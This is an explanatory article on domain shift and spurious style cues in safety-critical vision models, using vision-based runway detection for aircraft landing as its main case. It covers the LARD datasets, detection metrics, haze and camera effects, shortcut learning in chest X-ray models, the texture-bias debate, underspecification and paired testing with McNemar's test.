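# Domain shift and spurious style cues in safety-critical vision models, with aviation as the main case

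## What are domain shift and style cues in a vision system?

Domain shift is a difference between the images used to train a computer-vision model and the images it processes in use. A model trained to find runways in pictures taken on clear days may later be given one taken at dusk, in drizzle, with a different make of camera. The model's answer can change even though the runway has not moved and a pilot would still point to the same spot. Such an error does little harm in an application that sorts holiday photographs, but it can hurt people in an aircraft, a car or a hospital scanner. Engineers in those fields therefore want to know which changes in appearance a model can handle, and how to tell before it is used.

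Aircraft landing is a good main case because the correct answer is definite. A runway has four corners, and anyone can check whether the model put them in the right place.

### How a camera can guide a landing

Aircraft can already land automatically, but crews use automatic landing only in bad weather because the equipment is expensive to install and maintain and lowers the number of landings an airport can handle per hour (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025, *LARD*). A camera with a vision model might do the job more cheaply. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) gives such a system a more modest role, as a backup when satellite positioning or the radio beams of the instrument landing system are degraded or missing.

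Many designs split the work into three stages, a layout that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, take from the company Daedalean. First a neural network called an object detector draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the image to that box. A second network then finds the runway's four corners in the crop. The last stage needs no machine learning. The system looks up where the corners lie on the Earth and searches for the camera position from which those four points would land on the four pixels just found. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) sets this up as a "perspective-n-point" problem, which in its simplest form is to choose the pose β that minimises

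Σᵢ ‖kᵢ − π(Xᵢ, β)‖² / σᵢ²

Here kᵢ is the pixel position found for corner i, Xᵢ is the corner's known position on the ground, π is the camera projection, and σᵢ is the expected error, so corners with larger expected errors count for less. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for attitude, or only three if other instruments supply the attitude.

In one variant, described in *Robust Validation*, a single network outputs both the box and the corners, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest confidence. In another, described in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), a filter can then combine the computed position with data from other sensors.

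In every variant, errors in one stage carry into the next. A sample scenario in LARD 2.0 uses a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,024 pixels wide. In that image, a runway 45 metres wide, a common width at large airports, covers about 13 pixels at a distance of 3 kilometres. A system that judged distance from that width alone would misplace the aircraft by more than 200 metres if it misread the width by one pixel. Real solvers do better because they use all four corners, but these give only eight numbers for six unknowns. Close to the ground, the near corners can drop out of the picture, and solvers that rely on corners alone then lose their redundancy or fail outright, according to *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026).

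### Training sets, test sets and scores

A detector learns from a training set of images, each labelled with the correct answer. Its developers then evaluate it on a test set of other labelled images. LARD, a public dataset, labels each image with the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. Its training set holds 14,433 artificial images of 32 runways. Its test set holds 2,315 images, of which 2,221 are artificial views of 79 runways at airports absent from the training set and the other 94 come from videos of real landings. Keeping the airports separate matters because a model could otherwise score well by remembering a particular coastline or terminal. A good test score only covers the kinds of image in the test set, and the main LARD task assumes clear daylight without cloud or rain.

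Developers score a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. For a distant runway whose box is only 20 pixels wide, the same 20-pixel error gives an IoU of zero.

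Average precision (AP) scores a whole test set. Its users first choose an IoU threshold, often 0.5, and count a prediction as correct if it reaches the threshold. They then rank all predictions by the model's confidence and go down the list, tracking two fractions: precision, the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all true runways found so far. Say a test set has four runways and the detector returns five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision stays at 1 until the detector has found half the runways. After the fourth box, three predictions out of four are correct and recall is 0.75. The last runway never turns up. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. (The eleven-point recipe that Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway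 Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, describe averages precision at eleven recall levels and gives 0.68.)

An AP means very little without its threshold, because the threshold greatly affects it. On the same test runways, one detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained has an AP of 0.97 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.81 at 0.75, and 0.70 averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

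IoU also doesn't measure whether the predicted box contains all the runway corners needed to estimate position during landing. A box that cuts a tenth off one end of the true box has an IoU of 0.9 but may lose two corners, while a box that is 20% too large in both directions keeps every corner and has an IoU of only 0.69. The position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, so Zouzou and colleagues call a detection robust only if the predicted box passes the IoU threshold and encloses the whole true box.

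### Domain shift, more exactly

A domain shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(x, y) of images x and their correct answers y. This distribution is the product of P(x), how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y|x), how likely each answer is given the image.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. Such a shift can lower accuracy even though the model and the task are unchanged. Suppose a detector is right on 99% of daylight images and 80% of dusk images. On a test set with 95% daylight and 5% dusk images, it scores about 98%. At an airline that flies 40% of its approaches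 at dusk and the rest in daylight, its accuracy would be about 91%.

Hodge and colleagues list other causes besides darkness: faults such as a blurred camera or a vibrating mount, more fog than the designers expected, training data that over-represent some conditions, and use in a place the system wasn't designed for.

In a semantic shift, the scene contains new kinds of object or event. For example, a detector of open runways faces a semantic shift when it is shown a closed runway with crosses painted on it. Definitions of the term vary. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as a change in P(y), the mix of answers. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, first define it as a change in P(y|x) and later as the arrival of new categories. Hodge and colleagues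 use it for both new labels and changed meanings of old ones. In practice, the right answer may no longer be among the model's possible answers under a semantic shift, as it still is under a covariate shift.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions under which a machine-learning component is designed to work. The ODD for LARD 2.0 covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within set angles, in good weather and towards runways with standard threshold stripes.

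An image can fall inside the ODD and still be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike those in the model's training distribution. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never have learned the European sign if it appears in only a handful of training images.

### Content and style

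The content of an image consists of the properties that determine the correct answer, such as where the runway lies in the frame. Style consists of the properties that can change without changing that answer, such as brightness, haze, sensor noise or the look of a particular flight simulator.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, put this formally. An image is x = f(c, s), where c stands for content, s for style, and f for the process that turns the two into pixels. A pure change of style gives x′ = f(c, s′) with the same c. Their model lets content influence style, so the two need not be independent. A desert runway tends to come with dusty light. Where a style property went with the correct answer in the training data, and the model uses it although it does not determine the answer, it is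 a spurious style cue.

LARD 2.0 comes close to changing the style of an image while keeping its content fixed. Bougacha and colleagues send the same list of aircraft positions to five renderers, programs that produce an image from a given camera position: three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Textures and lighting differ, and the runway should stay in the same place, but the programs place the same coordinates at slightly different spots. An offset of a few metres at a runway corner makes the label useless, so the team had to build a separate table of corner positions for each program.

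Whether a feature counts as style or content depends on the task. Runway lights are style for a detector that must find the runway at any hour, since switching them on does not move the runway, but they are content for a system that must report whether the lights are on. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that ignores colour, which will do badly at telling red cars from yellow ones. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that brightness is a nuisance in many tasks but informative when the task is to identify the time of day. Snow is background in most image collections but has its own label in ImageNet-21K, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

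This has a consequence for anyone who borrows methods from general image recognition. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, count position and rotation among their examples of style, alongside brightness and image quality. For naming the object in a photograph that is sensible, because a dog in the left corner is still a dog. A landing system has to measure position and rotation, and a model that learned to ignore them would be worthless to it. (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen do say that the division can change with circumstances, and wonder whether grey is an integral part of an elephant.)

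A change of style is thus only one kind of covariate shift. If an airline begins to fly steeper approaches, P(x) changes because the runway's shape and position in the image change, even if the light and camera stay the same.

### From the scene to the pixels

Style enters an image at every step between the scene and the model. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes four of these steps: light arrives, the sensor converts it to an electrical signal, the camera processes the signal, and the result becomes an image. The process has a few more steps on an aircraft.

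The sun's angle sets the shadows, its light changes colour towards evening, and a low sun ahead can wash out the runway completely. The air between the runway and the aircraft then removes some of the light and adds scattered light. Raindrops or scratches on the windscreen bend and scatter the light that reaches it, and the lens darkens the edges of the frame, an effect called vignetting. *An End-to-End Real-World Camera Imaging Pipeline* (2024) treats vignetting as a distortion that depends on position in the image.

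Three main settings control exposure at the sensor. A higher ISO value brightens the image but can add noise, a slower shutter lets in more light but adds motion blur, and a wider aperture lets in more light but makes the zone of sharp focus shallower. Automatic exposure normally picks all three, and Baek and colleagues point out that manufacturers tune it to please human eyes, which may not suit a model.

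The camera then processes the image. *ISP4ML* (2019) lists the usual steps as removing noise, subtracting the black level, balancing the colours against a white reference, adjusting tones, filling in the missing colours at each pixel (demosaicing), correcting the colours, and applying a brightness curve known as gamma. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) tested a set of vision programs and found that the colour transformations hardly mattered, but leaving out demosaicing nearly doubled the error of a motion-tracking method, from 0.227 to 0.448, and leaving out gamma made a 3D reconstruction program fail entirely. These programs are old, but an invisible camera setting can still break a vision system.

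Compression and resizing come last, and both discard fine detail. At 6 kilometres, the 45-metre runway of the earlier example is only about 7 pixels wide, and shrinking the image to half its width leaves three or four. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, lists lens distortion, the type of image processing, compression and resolution among the differences between camera systems. It attributes more of its drop in vehicle detection performance to camera differences than to differences in the surroundings.

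How a picture is taken can affect a classifier's accuracy even when the subject is unchanged. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 photographs and photographed the prints under five light levels. With automatic exposure, a small print and a wide lens, twelve classifier configurations named the object correctly 54% of the time on average. With a larger print and more zoom, they did so 88% of the time. Twenty photographs are too few to take either number literally, but a 34-point gap on the same photographs is hard to attribute to chance. In the harder set-up, choosing the best exposure for each picture and model in hindsight raised accuracy from 54% to 79%, so the camera could have recorded much of the information that the classifiers lacked under automatic exposure.

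### What haze takes away

Haze can be worked through with a standard equation:

I = J·t + A(1 − t)

J is the light that would reach the camera from a point if the air were clear, A is the brightness of the haze, t is the fraction of that light that gets through the haze, and I is the light the camera receives. The term A(1 − t) shifts every point towards the same pale grey. The factor t shrinks the difference between any two points at the same distance, which is why haze lowers contrast.

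If the haze is even, t falls exponentially with distance. Take visibility V to mean the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%. Then at distance d

t = 0.05^(d/V)

For a runway 3 kilometres away, contrast falls to about 41% of its clear-air value when visibility is 10 kilometres, to 17% at 5 kilometres and to 5% at 3 kilometres. The same weather also gives very different images along a single approach:

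| Visibility | Contrast left at 6 km | at 3 km | at 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 17% | 41% | 74% |
| 5 km | 3% | 17% | 55% |
| 3 km | 0.25% | 5% | 37% |

On a grey scale from 0 to 255 that is proportional to light, white paint at 200 and asphalt at 80 differ by 120 levels in clear air. From 3 kilometres away, haze reduces that difference to 49 levels when visibility is 10 kilometres, 20 levels when it is 5 and 6 levels when it is 3. A fainter edge, such as a 10-level difference between old concrete and dry grass, shrinks to half a level at 3-kilometre visibility, and rounding can erase it. Stretching the contrast afterwards helps little because it amplifies the sensor's noise by the same factor. Yuan and colleagues make the general point that editing a finished image cannot recover what was lost while the image formed. Baek and colleagues report that some of their photographs, taken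 at extreme camera settings, had lost the features a model would need.

Haze is style by the definition above, since the runway stays where it is, but a detector can fail in haze for two different reasons. If paint and asphalt still differ by 49 levels, the runway is clearly visible, and a detector that misses it has probably come to depend on how runways look in clear air. Better training might fix that. If they differ by only 6 levels and the sensor is noisy, the image may not contain enough information to find the runway. In that case, more training on appearance will not help, and the system needs another sensor or an ODD that excludes such weather. A drop in AP alone does not distinguish the two cases, so a test in haze should also establish whether any method could still find the runway in the image.

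## Why does a vision model come to rely on style?

Training adjusts a network until it makes few errors on the training images. Using any property that helps to predict the label reduces those errors, even if the property is unrelated to the object, so a model that uses a style cue can score better in training than one that ignores it. With only two features, we can calculate exactly how much a model gains from such a cue and how much it can lose later.

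### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model must decide from two features whether an image contains a runway. The label y is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and the two are equally common. The first feature, c, is content, for instance a measure of how closely the edges in the image resemble those of a runway. It follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The second feature, s, is style, and is +1 or −1 depending on which of two cameras took the picture. In the training data, most of the runway pictures came from one camera and most of the rest came from the other, so s agrees with y in 95% of cases. Given y, the two features are independent.

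The best classifier adds up the evidence from both features in log odds. Content contributes the logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities, which simplifies nicely:

ln [ exp(−(c − 1)²/2) / exp(−(c + 1)²/2) ] = 2c

Style contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of the label it points to. The classifier therefore answers "runway" when 2c + 2.94s is positive, or equivalently when

c + 1.47s > 0

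Take an image that does contain a runway (the other case is symmetrical). If the camera is the usual one, s = +1 and the classifier is right whenever c exceeds −1.47. That threshold lies 2.47 standard deviations below the mean of c, so the classifier is right 99.3% of the time. If the camera is the unusual one, c must exceed +1.47, which lies 0.47 standard deviations above the mean, and the classifier is right only 31.8% of the time. Its overall accuracy depends on how often each case occurs:

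- as in training: 0.95 × 99.3% + 0.05 × 31.8% ≈ 96%
- if style becomes random: 0.5 × 99.3% + 0.5 × 31.8% ≈ 66%
- if the correlation reverses: 0.05 × 99.3% + 0.95 × 31.8% ≈ 35%

A classifier that uses content alone outputs "runway" when c is positive. Zero lies one standard deviation below the mean, so this classifier is right 84% of the time in all three situations.

Nothing has gone wrong in training here, because the camera carries information about the label and using it raises accuracy by 12 percentage points. Even after a mild shift, the classifier that uses the camera stays ahead of the one that doesn't, until the camera's agreement with the label falls to about 77%. But a classifier that used only the camera would already be right 95% of the time, so once training has found this cue, learning everything else about runways adds only one more point.

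A test set from the same source has the same 95% agreement, so the classifier scores 96% there too, and a developer choosing between the two classifiers would pick the one that uses the camera. Collecting ten times as many test images would only measure the 96% more precisely. The problem does show up in the errors. Among 1,000 test images, about 50 come from the unusual camera, and the classifier gets about 34 of those wrong, compared with 6 of the other 950. A developer who sorted the results by camera would see this immediately, but they would first have to suspect that the camera mattered.

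Researchers call this behaviour shortcut learning. The model solves the training task in a way that depends on how the data were collected, and fails on data from other sources.

### Models that recognised the hospital

The clearest real cases come from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on the first two sources could therefore use the hospital to predict the label, like the camera in the example above.

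Zech and colleagues scored the networks by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from both and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading even for Mount Sinai and the NIH, because the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each separately. The pooled figure is higher because the network could rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

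Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their images, so Zech and colleagues also built five training sets that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
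| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the hospital was useless as a cue, and the network did equally well on data from the training hospitals and from Indiana. As the rates moved apart, the score at the training hospitals rose and the score in Indiana, if anything, fell. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be chance, but the gaps between the last two columns in the unbalanced rows are too large to be.

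Even with the shortcut, the pooled network scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained at the NIH or Mount Sinai alone (0.725 and 0.756), though the margins of error were wide and overlapping. The shortcut was dangerous because it made the pooled network's test score far too optimistic, which would lead a doctor to trust the network too much.

The hospital was also very easy to recognise. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing it would not have helped much, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A network could also tell two Mount Sinai departments apart without error.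 When the researchers looked through the images afterwards, they found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its pictures with black and white inverted.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors for the disease on data with an even stronger cue. All their positive X-rays came from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly, like an agreement of 100% in the two-feature example. The researcher Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that such data allow a system to "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

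DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive X-rays, which others had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, showed a similar drop when tested on the first dataset. Using simpler models didn't close the gap.

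A drop this large could have other causes, such as the two sets showing the disease at different stages. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the images directly, swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 in log odds) for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none of these changed the output as much. The test proves that the network used the marker, but one pair of images can't establish how often the marker determines the answer.

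Testing at another hospital can still miss a shortcut if the other hospital shares it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and that some differences in how patients were positioned also carried over between the datasets. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network that detects sex will score above chance in both without using any information from the lungs. The researchers therefore attribute less than half of their networks' performance to signs of the disease, even though half of it carried over to the new hospitals.

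Later work checks the data for shortcuts before anyone trains a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one possible cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative X-rays, the cue is available as a shortcut. Both cues turned up in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, since each classifier can find only the cue it was made for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models a year into the pandemic, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. The worked example shows why, since adding images with the same 95% agreement does not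 change the best classifier.

A model can perform worse on new data without having relied on a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a partly later period. The disease, the patients and the way doctors used X-rays may all have changed in the meantime, and we can't tell these causes apart from the two scores alone.

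### Camera traces in general-purpose encoders

Photographs carry subtle marks of the camera and software that produced them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these marks in 47 visual encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images should have embeddings that are close together. Developers often build their own classifier or detector on top of a ready-made encoder, so any information about the camera in the embedding is also available to their system.

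The 47 encoders fall into three groups. Supervised encoders learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Self-supervised encoders learned without labels, by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. Vision-language encoders, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, learned to match pictures with their captions.

Ramos and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on embeddings from unmodified encoders to predict how each image had been processed. They used six settings of JPEG compression, three degrees of sharpening, three degrees of resizing and four methods of interpolation, many of them hard for a person to see. With the best vision-language encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time on compression, sharpening and resizing, compared with 17% for guessing on compression and 33% on the other two. Interpolation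 was harder to recognise. The self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

The camera itself is harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras, so a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and covered the central 95% of each image so that an encoder could not recognise the object. The signal from the remaining rim was weak, but every vision-language encoder still allowed the classifier to name the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance among nine manufacturers.

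Such a test proves that the information is in the embedding. It doesn't prove that anything further along uses it, so the researchers ran a second set of experiments in which an image takes the label of the training images nearest to it in the embedding. They varied which images shared the test image's processing:

- When all the training images had one kind of processing and the test image another, accuracy fell only slightly. A random mix had about the same effect.
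- When the images of the wrong categories shared the test image's processing and those of the right category did not, accuracy changed a great deal for some encoders. Compression mattered most, and vision-language encoders suffered most.

The first arrangement is the usual robustness test, which degrades every test image in the same way, and these encoders would have shown almost no weakness on it. Processing caused problems because it was correlated with the label, as the camera is in the two-feature example. A detector that passes a test on uniformly compressed images may therefore still use compression as a cue.

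The researchers also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photo as a query, an encoder had to find its match among many pictures of other things. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when those pictures came from a different type of camera than the query. When they came from the same type of camera as the query, an encoder with a near-perfect score could fall below 85% because it more often chose one of them instead of the match.

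Ramos and colleagues describe their most damaging set-ups as extreme, since no ordinary dataset compresses each category differently for each test image. Retraining an encoder on runway images may also weaken the traces, or strengthen them if the images came from one camera. The researchers suspect that self-supervised encoders retain less because their training alters colours and sharpness so heavily. Their own small trial supports this, but some vision-language encoders also retain little about compression without such training.

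### The dispute over texture

A hospital marker or a compression setting gets into the data by accident, but surface texture, such as an elephant's skin, belongs to the object and is a good guide to it nearly everywhere. Texture is still style for a runway detector, because resurfacing or rain can change how a runway's surface looks.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, drawn from 16 categories, and used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A style-transfer program combined the objects and textures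 into 1,280 conflicting images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with that of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of the conflicts. The network's design was the same, so the difference must come from the training data. In another test, a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still ranked the correct category in its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When trained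 and tested on the repainted pictures, it did so for only 10%. Training on ordinary ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn the shapes of whole objects.

The finding was very influential, and many researchers adopted the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what it measures. They point out that the program copied colours and small shapes along with the texture. It also covered the background, so the elephant's skin filled the whole picture while the cat's outline occupied only part of it. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, they object that putting two cues in conflict measures which one is more conspicuous, while a network may also depend heavily on the less conspicuous one.

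They instead removed one cue at a time and measured the share of its original accuracy that a network kept. They disturbed shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for the overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for the shape of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified versions of the same 800 pictures.

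| Share of accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when images lost much of their texture, but only 28% when shuffling broke up their parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance considerably.

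The 28% and the 80% are not directly comparable, because the shuffle removed a much larger share of the shape than the smoothing did of the texture. By the researchers' own metrics, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape in a picture, whereas a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. The researchers also acknowledge that the shuffle creates new edges between the pieces, which might confuse a network. Most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, which may make the networks look better than they are.

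The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a repeated small shape, such as a wall of bottles, as texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the shape of parts as shape. But the shuffle is evidence against the idea that these networks merely collect small patches from anywhere in the image. Shuffling leaves each piece, about 37 pixels wide, intact, so such a network should have coped well. Unless the new edges between pieces caused the drop in accuracy, the basic ResNet-50 needed to see how the pieces fitted together.

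The two designs also measure different things, which correspond roughly to two of the shifts in the worked example. Removing a cue measures what a model loses without it, much as when style becomes random. A conflict measures what happens when the cue indicates the wrong class, as when the correlation reverses. A landing system could encounter both. Haze hides the texture of a runway, and a newly paved taxiway beside an old runway may have the texture that most runways had in training. A network could handle the haze but fail with the taxiway.

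Reliance on texture also depends on the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of images and found that medical networks depended more on colour, while networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. The aerial images are the most similar of these to images from a landing camera. But the task was to name the type of land, and a field or a housing estate is more or less defined by its texture, so the result is weak evidence about a detector that has to find the corners of a runway.

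### Equal test scores, different models

In the two-feature example, the best classifier has to use the camera, because content is noisy and the camera adds information that content lacks. The example therefore goes beyond strict covariate shift, since the probability of a runway given both features changes along with the cue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on more than the picture, so a model had to use the marks to do as well as possible on those data. If the failure is structural, two networks trained in the same way should both have it.

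In many vision tasks, the content of the image is enough to determine the answer. With a clear picture of a runway, for example, one model could ignore style without losing any accuracy, while another might use style and do just as well on the test set. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores. Which model it returns may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting values.

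The two-feature example also illustrates this. The classifier outputs "runway" when c + ws is positive, where w is the weight on the camera. The best weight is 1.47, but training might stop slightly above or below it.

| Weight w | Accuracy as in training | Style random | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 74% | 52% |
| 1.47 | 96.0% | 66% | 35% |
| 2 | 95.7% | 58% | 20% |

On a test set from the training source, the first and last classifiers differ by about 0.3 points, too little to detect reliably with a thousand images. After a reversal, they differ by 32 points. Choosing between them by test score would, on average, favor the one that does worse after the reversal.

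D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied only choices that leave the ordinary test score unchanged, such as the seed, and then gave the resulting models stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test does not cover. They found evidence of underspecification in all four areas. Differences between the models' stress-test results point to underspecification because a structural conflict should lower the performance of all the models together. Even models that were identical except for the seed could rely on different shortcuts.

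Retraining a runway detector, even on the same images, gives it a different set of weights. The new detector may perform differently at dusk or in drizzle although its test score hasn't changed, so it needs its own stress tests even if the previous version passed.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test. The first splits an ordinary test set by some property, such as the camera used, and scores each part separately. The second uses test images from a different distribution, such as those from another hospital. The third compares a model's outputs on matched versions of the same image that differ in only one respect. This comes closest to isolating a style cue, because the content is the same by construction. Matched images are hard to obtain in real flight, because the aircraft moves while the light changes. Renderers can come close to producing them, as the five in LARD 2.0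 do.

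## How much do aircraft vision models change when only the appearance changes?

A tester can count how many of a model's answers change between matched images, which differ in only one property, such as the time of day or the renderer. The main public aviation studies instead report a score for each condition, and comparing two scores can miss many of these changes.

### Counting changed answers

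In an invented example, a tester renders images from 1,000 camera positions in two styles, A and B, and runs the same runway detector on both sets.

| | Found in style B | Missed in style B |
|---|---|---|
| Found in style A | 900 | 60 |
| Missed in style A | 10 | 30 |

The detector finds 960 runways in style A and 910 in style B, so it scores 96% and 91%. In style B it misses 60 runways that it had found in style A and finds 10 that it had missed, so 70 answers change even though the totals differ by only 50.

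The standard test for paired outcomes, called McNemar's test, uses only those 70. If neither style were harder than the other, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. In 70 tosses we'd expect 35 losses, give or take about 4. Sixty is six standard deviations away, and the chance of so uneven a split in either direction is about one in a billion. With b losses and c gains, the usual shortcut is

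χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 50² / 70 ≈ 36

and anything above 3.84 counts as significant at the 5% level.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval for the drop is 5 points plus or minus 1.6. With a different set of 1,000 positions for each style, the margin would be 2.2 points, because one set could have had harder positions by chance.

McNemar's test only compares the number of losses with the number of gains. If the detector had lost 35 runways and gained 35, the two scores would be identical and χ² would be zero, yet 70 answers would have changed. Finding a different runway in the same light doesn't help a crew whose runway the detector misses, so testers should report both losses and gains. When a study gives only the two scores, they still limit how many answers could have changed. With 40 misses in one style and 90 in the other, between 50 and 130 answers changed.

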